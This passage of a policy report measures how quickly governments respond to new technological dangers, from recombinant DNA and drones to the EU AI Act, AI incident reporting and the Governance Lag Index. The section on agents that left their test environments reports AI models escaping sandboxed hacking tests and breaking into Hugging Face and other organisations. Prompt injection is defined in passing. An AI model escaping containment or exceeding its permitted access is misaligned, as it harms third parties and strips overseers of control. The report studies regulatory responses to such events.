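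Deadlines also seem to speed up rulemaking, even though agencies miss many of them. MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, examined laws passed from 1995 to 2014 and agency rules from 1997 to 2014. When one party controlled both chambers and the presidency, Congress set more deadlines and agencies finished rules faster, and faster still if the law included a deadline. MacDonald and McGrath think that a party in full control hurries because it expects to lose power before long. The FAA missed Congress's 2015 deadline for admitting drones to the national airspace, but it might have taken even longer without one.

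Unified government made no difference in the Interior data. The results may differ because the Interior data cover the time from the law to the first draft and end in 1990, whereas MacDonald and McGrath looked at how quickly agencies completed rules in a later period. Without a deadline, an agency still has a legal duty to act within a "reasonable" time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains, but what counts as reasonable is open to argument.

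*Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Mills, 2019) tracked economically significant rules proposed over four years and found that agencies finished sooner when they closely involved a wider range of staff, possibly because lawyers and economists who join early raise their objections before the text is settled. A review of more than 360 major rules in The Regulatory Review found that rules with longer comment periods generally took longer to complete. Agencies probably allow more time for comments on contested rules, so shortening the comment period might not save much time.

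### Laws in the European Union

EU laws can also be timed from proposal to passage. The European Commission publishes a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must then approve the same text. The law passes at *first reading* if their negotiators reach a deal early, and otherwise goes to a second reading. From 2019 to 2024, laws settled at first reading took an average of 17 months from the proposal, and those settled at second reading took 39. Part of the 22-month difference arises because laws that go to a second reading tend to be ones on which negotiators were already stuck.

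Political scientists who have studied the speed of EU lawmaking generally find that proposals move more slowly when member states disagree. Disagreement matters less where the Council decides by qualified majority (55% of the states with 65% of the population), because a few governments can't block a law on their own. Where the Council must be unanimous, as on tax, a single government can hold out for concessions.

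Adopting a law is only part of the wait. The Commission might spend a year drafting the proposal, and the final law might give companies two years to prepare. Both figures are assumptions, but neither is unusual.

| Stage | Settled at first reading | Settled at second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting (assumed) | 12 months | 12 months |
| Proposal to adoption (average, 2019–24) | 17 months | 39 months |
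| Transition period (assumed) | 24 months | 24 months |
| **Proposal to application** | **41 months** | **63 months** |
| **Start of drafting to application** | **53 months** | **75 months** |

So an EU law that passes fairly smoothly starts to apply about three and a half years after the Commission proposes it, and nearly four and a half years after drafting begins. The Digital Services Act took close to that long, applying 38 months after it was proposed. The transition period is the easiest part to shorten, since lawmakers can write an earlier date into the law, but companies and regulators then have less time to prepare. Disputed laws can take longer than the averages suggest. The AI Act passed at first reading, but it entered into force more than three years after it was proposed.

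### What the clocks miss

Nearly all of these statistics cover only the time after an agency or the Commission has decided to act. The case histories start from a warning, and much of the delay in them came before any proposal. Britain, for example, published its Green Paper on online safety more than six years after paediatricians warned about social media and children, and a count like the EU's would leave out those years.

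Counts of notice-and-comment rules can miss other responses entirely, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about grants, military affairs and foreign affairs from that procedure. NIH could therefore attach its recombinant DNA Guidelines to research money without notice and comment, and the same is true of the 2026 conditions on buying synthetic DNA. Such counts can also miss the twenty years that officials spent considering the synthetic DNA conditions.

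The largest omission is rules that agencies never wrote. The Interior figures give a rough idea of the scale because they start from laws. About two-thirds of the laws that required or allowed a rule had produced no draft after four years. Many of the laws that only allowed a rule may never have needed one, so this is not a failure rate. But a study that started from drafts would include none of these laws. The databases also don't record cases where an agency considers a new danger but publishes nothing because it decides a rule would not be worth the lawsuit. The Yackees acknowledge that they could not test for this.

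## Which institutional features went with timely action

The five cases range from one where a rule already existed at the first warning to one where the rule will apply in full 25 years after it. Each row below covers one government's response to one danger. Social media has two rows because its dangers became public years apart.

| Case | Warning date | Reaction time | Rule time | Revision time | Effect |
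|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (US) | September 1973 | 12½ months | 33 months | 30 months | Nearly everyone complied, but the danger proved tiny |
| Cryptography (US) | July 1977 | none, the rule came first | none, the rule came first | over 20 years | Slowed mass-market products, did not stop determined users |
| Drones (US) | December 2013 | none, guidelines came first | 2 years | 17 months, when a court struck the rule down | Unknown, compliance data are missing |
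| Social media: hate speech (Germany) | August 2015 | none, a minister raised the alarm | 2 years 4 months | 3½ years | Somewhat less hateful posting |
| Social media: children (Australia) | March 2011 | about 4 years | 14 years 8 months | none yet | Fewer accounts, little change in use |
| Synthetic DNA orders (US) | July 2002 | about 2 years | 25 years 3 months, when the policy applies in full | none yet | 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill disguised orders in 2024 |

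In four of the six rows, a binding rule was in force within three years of the warning, so governments are not always slow. But this count depends heavily on which rows are included. An American row for social media would have no rule time, because no federal law penalises platforms for either harm.

Rules made quickly were also not always good. Cryptography has the shortest rule time in the table but the longest revision time. The rules on recombinant DNA were the best obeyed, but they guarded against a danger that hardly existed.

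### Seven features and five cases

Seven features of these histories might explain how quickly governments responded. The table codes each one for the American cases and for Germany's hate speech law.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Cryptography | Drones | Social media | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency already had authority | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Funding or licensing lever | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
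| Few, identifiable actors | Yes | At first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Something physical to control | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | No | Yes |
| Triggering incident | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Statutory deadline | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Built-in way to revise | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |

Several cases are coded "partly" because an authority, deadline or review process existed but was incomplete. Federal agencies could set conditions for the scientists they funded but had no similar power over private laboratories. The FAA regulated aircraft, but Congress had barred it from making new rules for most hobby drones, and the deadline Congress set was for admitting drones to the airspace, not for registering them. German criminal law already banned the posts in question but did not require platforms to delete them within a day or a week. NIH could amend its Guidelines but had no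 timetable for doing so, and HHS promised regular reviews of its DNA guidelines but let the reviews lapse.

The five cases are too few to show which features led to timely action. Seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways, and five cases cover at most five of them, so many different explanations will fit the cases perfectly. For example, synthetic DNA is the only case with a clear triggering incident, and it took the longest, but that is not a good reason to conclude that such incidents slow governments down.

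A feature could also match the outcomes by coincidence. If a coin toss decided whether each case had a given feature, that feature would match the pattern of fast and slow responses in all five cases one time in 32. With seven such features, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about one in five. Whoever codes the cases already knows how each one turned out, which could bias the coding.

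More well-chosen cases would help. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* that researchers seeking lessons for AI have mostly picked cases by intuition. They instead scored American federal agencies on five measures, including the share of staff with doctorates, large fines against big companies and how often an agency's regulations mention risk assessment. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with nearly twice the score of the runner-up, the Federal Reserve. But none of the measures concerns speed, so a high score doesn't show that an agency acts on time. By 1985 the EPA had missed most of its Clean Air Act deadlines.

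### Contrasts within a case

Comparing two responses to the same danger gets round some of this, because most of the circumstances are the same.

The clearest comparison comes from Britain's response to the Gatwick closure. Ministers widened the no-fly zones in twelve weeks by amending an existing order, but new police powers needed an Act of Parliament and took 28 months. Both measures followed the same incident in the same country, and the main difference was whether ministers could act under existing law. Police searches are more contentious than no-fly zones, so the legal route may not explain the whole gap.

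Washington regulated recombinant DNA research quickly by attaching rules to federal funding, but the NIH Guidelines bound only scientists with federal grants, not companies, and Congress never closed that gap. Companies appear to have complied anyway, so the gap affected their behaviour less than their legal obligations. Some cities did extend the rules to companies, starting with Cambridge, Massachusetts. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* reports that the Cambridge review board worked under the threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules the council would accept, and that it asked for regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. Civic groups negotiated local rules in at least six other places, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego.

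The FAA quickly required drone registration but has been slow to regulate flights beyond the operator's sight, although it had authority over aircraft in both cases. Registration was simple, whereas for the later rule the agency has to decide whether a small plane must give way to a drone. This contrast is weaker evidence about institutions, because any agency would have taken longer over the harder question.

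Asquer and Krachkovskaya, in *Uncertainty, institutions and regulatory responses to emerging technologies*, compare American and European responses to CRISPR, a precise gene-editing method developed from 2012. They argue that existing rules usually govern a new technology by default until somebody changes them. The EU's top court ruled that an existing directive on genetically modified organisms covered CRISPR crops, which kept most of them off the European market. The American government reviewed and adjusted its existing framework, and ended up more permissive than the EU.

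By the usual measure both were fast, because the rules were older than the technology. But old rules may not suit new technology, as the munitions list did not suit software. Asquer and Krachkovskaya warn that officials who do nothing are in effect choosing the old rule. They base their model on one technology in two places and present it as a set of hypotheses.

Judges had the power to exclude the polygraph, or lie detector, from trials, but nobody had similar control over its use in hiring. John Larson built an improved version in 1921. In the 1922 murder trial of James Frye, a judge refused to admit a polygraph result, and the case led to a rule that scientific evidence must rest on generally accepted methods, which kept the device out of court. Judges needed no new law because they already decided what evidence juries hear. By 1983, Americans outside the federal government were taking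 more than a million polygraph tests a year for jobs, and Congress did not ban most private employers from using them until 1988.

### Two fast responses from outside the five

If existing authority matters, regulators that responded quickly in other cases should have had it too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the American car safety regulator both responded quickly. They are on this list because they were fast, so they can show whether quick responses went with these features, but not whether regulators with the features usually act quickly.

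After the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the SEC's chair called in the heads of the stock exchanges. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, drafted rules for pausing trading in individual stocks. The SEC (2010) put the proposals out for public comment about two weeks after the crash. It approved them on June 10, 35 days after the crash, and expected the exchanges to start using them the next day. A rule can evidently go through public comment and still be adopted quickly when those who must follow it have written it.

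The first version covered only the large companies in the S&P 500 index and was a pilot due to expire on December 10. The SEC proposed a wider version on June 30. By September 10, 92 days after the first version, it had extended the pauses to the companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. An expiry date obliges officials to revisit a rule, which a promise of regular reviews had not done at HHS.

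The SEC was also adapting a familiar tool. Market-wide trading pauses already existed, but the fall on May 6 had not been steep enough to trigger them. When the SEC approved the new rules 35 days later, its staff were still considering what to do about possible contributors to the wild prices, such as quotes that traders post without meaning to trade at them.

In most of the United States, drivers must stop while a school bus is loading children. A software release in the late summer of 2025 made some driverless cars from Waymo, which Alphabet owns, stop for a bus and then set off again because the software had determined that they were blocking it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the official recall filing, dates the first known case to September 22.

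| Step | Date | Days since the first known case |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opens an investigation | October 17, 2025 | 25 |
| Waymo begins installing a software fix | November 5, 2025 | 44 |
| All 3,067 affected cars have the fix | November 17, 2025 | 56 |
| Waymo files a formal recall | December 10, 2025 | 79 |

NHTSA had long had the power to investigate defects. A single company owned every affected car and could repair them all remotely, without tracing owners or booking garages. Yet Richard Pierce singled out the agency for its slowness in making rules. Unlike a recall, which enforces an existing duty, a rule creates a new one.

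The recall changed the software in Waymo's cars, but one of them later passed a stopped school bus because of a remote assistant's mistake. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company had refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed the new software was good enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

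NHTSA opened a second inquiry on November 9, 2026, to check whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said every car had the update. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is weaker evidence than an absence of violations, but it may mean that later changes helped. The regulator took 25 days to open its first inquiry, and it started checking the remedy about ten months after the January incident.

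### Features present, action late

Synthetic DNA is the hardest case to fit to a checklist of features that go with timely action. It is coded the same as recombinant DNA on every feature except a triggering incident, which only synthetic DNA had. In both cases officials could attach conditions to research grants, there were few actors and the material was physical. Yet the recombinant DNA rule took 33 months, while the synthetic DNA rule will have taken 25 years.

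Whether work stopped while officials deliberated, which the seven features don't cover, may help explain some of the cases but not others. In 1974 biologists stopped the riskiest experiments and wanted rules so that they could start again. DNA companies kept filling orders, and many screened them voluntarily, so nobody was waiting for a decision. But the White House took more than three years to replace its 2014 pause on funding some virus experiments, even though the affected scientists were waiting. Delivery companies have also been waiting for the FAA's rule on flights beyond the operator's sight, although the agency has authority, a licensing lever and a statutory deadline. Pilots of small aircraft object to the draft, which may matter more than any of these factors.

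Pierce counts steamboat inspection as a success, but *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on lessons for AI, lists the Steamboat Acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871 among regulatory efforts that failed to prevent harm. Both judgments could be right if the 1852 inspection board made boats much safer but not safe enough, which would fit with Congress legislating again in 1871. The note sensibly recommends technical expertise and adaptive frameworks, though the 1852 board already had expert inspectors.

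### What other collections of cases conclude

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, Vermeer (2024) draws on nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Vermeer judges these cases by outcome, not by how fast governments acted, and stresses lasting agreement on norms, physical assets that governments can control, and partnership between government and the private sector.

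Shared norms helped in two of the five cases. Biologists who agreed about the risk obeyed a voluntary pause, and the NSA's arrangement for reviewing cryptography papers worked while academics accepted its purpose. Vermeer thinks encryption policy failed partly because that agreement broke down and companies felt shut out. But agreement can also make a law look unnecessary. DNA companies had shared standards from 2009, and officials had already chosen to rely on guidelines. Agreement also doesn't restrain everyone. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies from gene-edited embryos, in violation of Chinese regulations and after years of public warnings. Other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it.

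The evidence that physical assets matter is stronger for the effectiveness of regulation than for its speed. Germany regulated social media in 28 months with nothing physical to control, because it could fine a few large companies. Drones are physical, but owners can still avoid registering them. The nuclear record is Vermeer's best evidence. President Kennedy expected 15 to 25 countries to have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built them.

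*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* treats the same history as a warning about the secrecy system, which officials used to intimidate critics and which did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. When American journals began withholding papers on fission, Soviet physicists noticed the gap and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible. Controls on uranium and plutonium have worked better than controls on knowledge, which is consistent with Vermeer's argument.

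The essay and the RAND report disagree more directly about recombinant DNA. Vermeer credits the scientific community with designing the rules that let its research continue safely. The essay calls the biologists' self-policing a small part of a much larger public negotiation. NIH issued its Guidelines on the day of the first Cambridge hearing, so the city's residents can't have shaped them, which supports Vermeer. But the residents did shape the first American rules that applied to laboratories without federal money, which supports the essay.

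Vermeer's model of partnership is the early Internet, which the American government funded and then handed to private bodies. Vermeer acknowledges that this had a drawback, since the engineers who set the Internet's standards once refused a government request to make lawful interception easier. Vermeer also notes that nobody saw risks to human safety at the start. By the time such risks appeared on social media, Section 230 already shielded the platforms from liability.

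International agreements raise a different problem, which is whether anyone can check compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arms-control and export-control arrangements and lists verification first among its lessons. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff from 1973 to 1991, and the outside world learned of the programme from defectors. The treaty had a widely shared norm and covered physical laboratories that could be inspected, both of which would count in its favour under Vermeer's themes. Inspections do not guarantee detection either, since an Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002.

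The two reports also seem to disagree about consensus, because Vermeer uses the word for a shared view of the danger and Wasil and colleagues use it for a voting rule. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, can change its control lists only if every member agrees. Russia has used this rule to block updates, and other members have had to impose controls separately. A shared view of the danger may help a government write its first rule, but requiring unanimity makes that rule very hard to revise.

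*Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), an essay from George Washington University on commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet, discusses whether a new technology needs a new framework or whether existing authorities can handle at least some of the risks. On speed alone, the cases favour existing authorities, because the quick responses in Britain, at the SEC and at NHTSA all came from officials using powers they already had. But those officials could do only what their powers allowed, a limit the FAA ran into when it tried to register hobbyists' drones.

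## AI regulation so far: dates, enforcement and datasets

Italy was the first country to act against ChatGPT, and it too relied on existing powers. OpenAI released the chatbot on November 30, 2022, and Italy's data protection authority moved against it 120 days later under the EU's general privacy law. OpenAI took the service offline in Italy and restored it about a month later with new privacy notices and a way for users to object to the use of their data. The authority could demand these changes because they concerned personal data, but it could not have used a privacy law to find out whether the model helped people write malware.

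| Response | Date | Days since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Italy acts against ChatGPT under privacy law | March 30, 2023 | 120 |
| China's rules on generative AI take effect | August 15, 2023 | 258 |
| President Biden signs an executive order on AI | October 30, 2023 | 334 |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | December 8, 2023 | 373 |
| The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2, 2025 | 976 |
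| The European Commission can enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | 1,341 |

These figures measure time from a product launch rather than a warning, so they are not reaction times in the strict sense, but they use the same start date for all four governments.

China was the first to write new rules. Its internet regulator published draft measures on April 11, 2023, and the final version took effect 126 days later. The regulator did not need a legislative vote, and it could build on its recent rules on recommendation algorithms and AI-made video and audio. It also softened the draft, for example by asking companies to take steps to improve the accuracy of their training data rather than guarantee it. The measures cover only services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a Chinese laboratory that uses a model only internally.

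Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly because they don't need a vote in Congress.

### The AI Act's calendar

The AI Act covers far more than any of these measures, and it took much longer. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and power products like ChatGPT. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, during the negotiations, and lawmakers wrote a new chapter for such models.

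| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | April 21, 2021 | |
| Entry into force | August 1, 2024 | 39 months |
| First bans apply | February 2, 2025 | 45 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2, 2025 | 51 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | 63 months |
| High-risk duties, listed uses | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 months |
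| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 months |

The last two rows concern the core of the original proposal. The first covers listed uses, including hiring, education, policing and border control, where a machine's bad decision can deprive someone of a job or their liberty. The second covers AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. An ordinary EU law starts to apply about three and a half years after it is proposed, but the first of these duties will take more than six and a half.

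The delay comes from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission argued that companies could not comply on time because the technical standards they were meant to follow were not ready. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. That took 250 days, about half the average for an EU law settled at first reading. The original deadline helped speed up the talks, because missing it would have left companies with duties that the Commission thought they could not meet.

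The AI Act's revision time was therefore just under two years, shorter than the 30 months NIH took to relax its recombinant DNA rules. But NIH changed rules that laboratories had been following, after specialists had studied the risk. The EU postponed duties that nobody had yet followed, so lawmakers could not learn from experience with them.

### The nudification ban

The same amendment added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban was a response to nude images of this kind produced by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes global outrage over the images early in the year.

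The Commission's bill was already before Parliament when this happened. Members added a ban to their version in March, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records, and the governments accepted it in May. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers systems sold for making such images and those sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second part matters because a ban on specialised apps would have missed Grok, which is a general chatbot.

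The EU's rule took about eleven months counting from the Grok scandal, but nine years counting from December 2017, when the press first reported such images.

| Danger and start of the clock | First binding rule | Rule time |
|---|---|---|
| Biased predictions of reoffending, May 2016 | European Union, due December 2027 | 11 years 6 months |
| Fake sexual images of real people, December 2017 | United States, May 2025 | 7 years 5 months |
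| | European Union, December 2026 | 9 years |
| Chatbots, November 2022 (a launch, not a warning) | China, August 2023 | 8½ months |
| | European Union, August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |

The first row starts with an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica found that COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The EU's AI Act treats such tools as high-risk, but it does not bind American courts, and no comparable federal rule does either.

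### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 a danger emerged that the Commission could, at least in principle, address immediately under the AI Act. AI developers test how well their models can hack by giving them targets inside a closed computer environment. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped such an environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

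Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On July 30 it announced that its models had hacked three organisations (PBS News, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026).

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began three days later. One business group, quoted in Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

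| Step | Date | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discloses three more intrusions | July 30 | 9 |
| Commission's enforcement powers begin | August 2 | 12 |
| First formal requests for information | August 24 | 34 |
| Press reports that the Commission is investigating both companies | October 14 | 85 |
| Press reports that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings | December 4 | 136 |

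The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information 34 days after OpenAI's disclosure and 22 days after it gained the power to do so (date from Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). American regulators moved at a similar pace in the Waymo and flash-crash cases.

The comparison is too generous to the AI Office, though, because it might well have sent much the same requests if nobody had been hacked. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, many of which had to explain only how they complied with copyright rules. Developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, access for outside testers and how they monitor their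 models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the security questions were about stopping humans or AI from stealing a model (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

It is also unclear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office made formal requests after finding those documents insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to the two companies to October, which would mean the response to the incidents themselves took more than twice as long.

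Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, about four and a half to six and a half months after the first disclosure. As of December 6, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If the case then took as long as the first one under the Digital Services Act, in which the Commission fined X almost two years after opening proceedings, a fine would come around the end of 2028, after the companies had released many new models.

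The AI Office can act before that. It can demand documents, then test a model itself, and then order changes, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in the first months will decide whether companies take the accompanying code of practice seriously. The office has limited staff for this, with 40 of 140 working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

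### Does the Act reach a laboratory test?

The Act's exemption for research may be a bigger obstacle than staffing. Both companies' models escaped during internal tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc.

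The case for the Commission's reading is that the law requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks. It would be odd if that duty did not apply where those risks first appeared. The case against it is that the law exempts research, and these tests look a lot like research. A similar uncertainty about whether the American munitions list covered encryption lasted more than twenty years.

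Companies also have to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, but the Act does not make clear how bad an incident must be to qualify. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, an online software library. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the library in May, partly by looking for a way to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

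If the researchers are right, the RubyGems incident came two months before the one that made headlines, and European regulators learned of it from outsiders. The date of the first warning that agents could escape from tests would then depend on what a company chose to disclose. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such problems faster, which it can change at any time.

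### The United States and Britain

No American agency had a law like the AI Act to apply to the July incidents, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its general consumer protection power over unfair or deceptive practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had begun investigating in the summer and wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

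This is another case of a regulator using existing authority, and it was at least as fast as action under the EU's new powers. The usual limit applies. The FTC can ask whether a company misled its customers about safety, but that is an indirect way to deal with a model that attacked someone who was not a customer.

Members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by proposing to require that developers be able to shut down a model that poses a severe risk, Tech Policy Press reports. The Take It Down Act, the main federal law prompted by worries about generative AI so far, deals only with intimate images.

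State legislatures have done more than Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill on the most powerful AI models in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. Since January 1, 2026, it has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A Texas AI law took effect the same day. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024, then postponed it before it took effect, as the EU later did. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so some may be struck down.

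Britain has acted least through law. In July 2024, the government promised legislation on the most powerful models. In a speech 28 months later, on November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Business Quarter (December 2026) reports that he expects international principles to come before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee called in September for a bill.

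There is a reasonable argument for seeking an international agreement before passing a British law. The strongest models mostly come from American companies, and a British law alone might not change how they train them. But a G20 agreement needs the consent of governments that disagree about AI, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls has shown that one member can hold up the rest. If Britain waits for such an agreement, the time it takes to make its rules will depend on the slowest participant.

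### What the Governance Lag Index measures

Picking a handful of laws has the same weakness as picking five historical cases. Larger datasets on AI regulation would help, but the existing ones are small and new.

The most direct attempt is the Governance Lag Index from Failure First, a project on the safety of robots and other AI that acts in the physical world. It covers 90 events from 2013 to early 2026, including crashes of self-driving cars, attacks that fool image-recognition software, and laboratory demonstrations of ways to hijack a chatbot or a robot. For each one it tries to record four dates:

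- when somebody first publicly documented the problem
- when a non-binding framework, such as an official standard, first acknowledged it
- when a binding law covering it passed
- when an enforcement body became able to act on it

The lag is the number of days from the first date to the last. Only 9 of the 90 events have both dates. Their median lag is 2,032 days, about five and a half years, and the lags range from 65 to 3,008 days.

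The index separates guidance, law and enforcement, which many counts of AI rules do not. This distinction is useful for *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. Researchers documented the attack in September 2022. An American standards framework mentioned the general problem 136 days later, and the AI Act's first bans took effect 737 days after that. Failure First notes that those bans cover prompt injection only indirectly, and as of March 2026 it had found no regulator able to enforce a rule aimed at the attack.

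But the median lag is weak evidence. With only nine cases, it is just the fifth-longest lag. Four of the nine concern self-driving vehicles, which have an established regulator in the United States, so they may not be a good guide to chatbots. The project chose the events and coded the dates itself, and the dataset is labelled version 0.1.

The 81 unfinished cases are a more serious problem. Leaving them out makes governments look faster than they are, as does leaving out technologies that governments never regulate. When some patients are still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers count each one as having survived at least that long. The same method would work here, though with nine in ten cases unfinished, it might show only that the typical lag is longer than the data can measure.

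However, not all 81 cases are governance failures. Some are attacks that researchers have shown only in simulation, and a general product-safety law may be enough for some of these. Failure First calls the cases "no governance", but a missing date in its spreadsheet could also mean that no specific rule was needed.

The shortest and longest lags both look doubtful. The shortest is 65 days, for the Waymo school-bus recall. The project defines a lag as ending when a regulator becomes able to act, and NHTSA had been able to order recalls for decades, so this lag should be zero. Removing the case raises the average lag from 1,825 days across nine cases to 2,045 across eight.

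The longest lag, 3,008 days, is for COMPAS. Failure First measures it to 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. But the Act's duties for tools like COMPAS will not apply until December 2027, which would make the lag about 4,200 days. The Act also applies in Europe, but the courts that use COMPAS are in the United States.

Failure First also compares its median with 12 to 36 months for a new type of aircraft and 36 to 84 months for a new class of drug, and concludes that AI governance is slower than either. But the aircraft and drug figures measure regulatory delay, while the AI figure measures regulatory lag. It would be fairer to compare the AI figure with the time from the first fatal air crashes to the first aviation laws.

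### Counts of rules and other clocks

Another analysis used news archives, search data and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. It found that the rate of events rose from 0.15 a month (about two a year) before ChatGPT's launch to 1.00 a month afterwards. These rates imply small totals of roughly 14 events in the eight years before the launch and 37 in the three years after it.

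ChatGPT very probably caused some of this. EU lawmakers would not have written the chapter on general-purpose models in the same way without it, and China's measures responded to a wave of chatbots. But some of the later events, including the AI Act, were already on the way. The study's statistical tests could not establish whether public attention drives regulation or whether products, news coverage and laws were all increasing together. News coverage of AI was most positive during regulators' busiest period, which does not fit well with the idea that governments act only after a scare.

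The same analysis timed how long four jurisdictions took to regulate six AI milestones. China was the fastest on every milestone that any of them had finished regulating, taking 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 for GPT-4, the more powerful model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Both figures measure the same response, the generative AI measures that took effect on August 15, 2023, and the GPT-4 figure is lower only because GPT-4 came out later. A government that passes one broad law will always seem to react fastest to whatever was released just before it. China's median is 10.2 months or 31 months depending on how the milestones are grouped, so it is better to quote both.

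Stanford University's AI Index, the best-known annual count, found 25 AI-related federal regulations in the United States in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Counts of rules or laws measure how much governments do, but not whether they acted in time.

### Doublings during a lag

A lag of three years matters more if the technology changes quickly. One way to express this is to divide the lag by the time AI capability takes to double:

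doublings = lag ÷ doubling time

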